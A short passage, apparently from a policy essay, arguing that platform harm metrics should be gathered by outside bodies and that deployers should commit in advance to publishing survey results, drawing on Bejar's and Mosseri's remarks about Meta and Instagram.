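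Publishing figures can also distort what a company does. Bejar describes Meta as a company that uses metrics to decide how many people work on a problem and treats unmeasured problems as if they didn't exist. That is a reason to measure harm, but staff whose bonuses depend on quick replies may close difficult cases too soon. An outside body should therefore send the test reports and, if possible, run the surveys.

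Before it knows the results, the deployer should also commit to publishing them. Mosseri said Instagram does not generally share its survey results, and the 2021 figures became public only through Bejar and the courts. When a deployer announces the questions, sample size and publication date in advance, people will notice if the results never appear.
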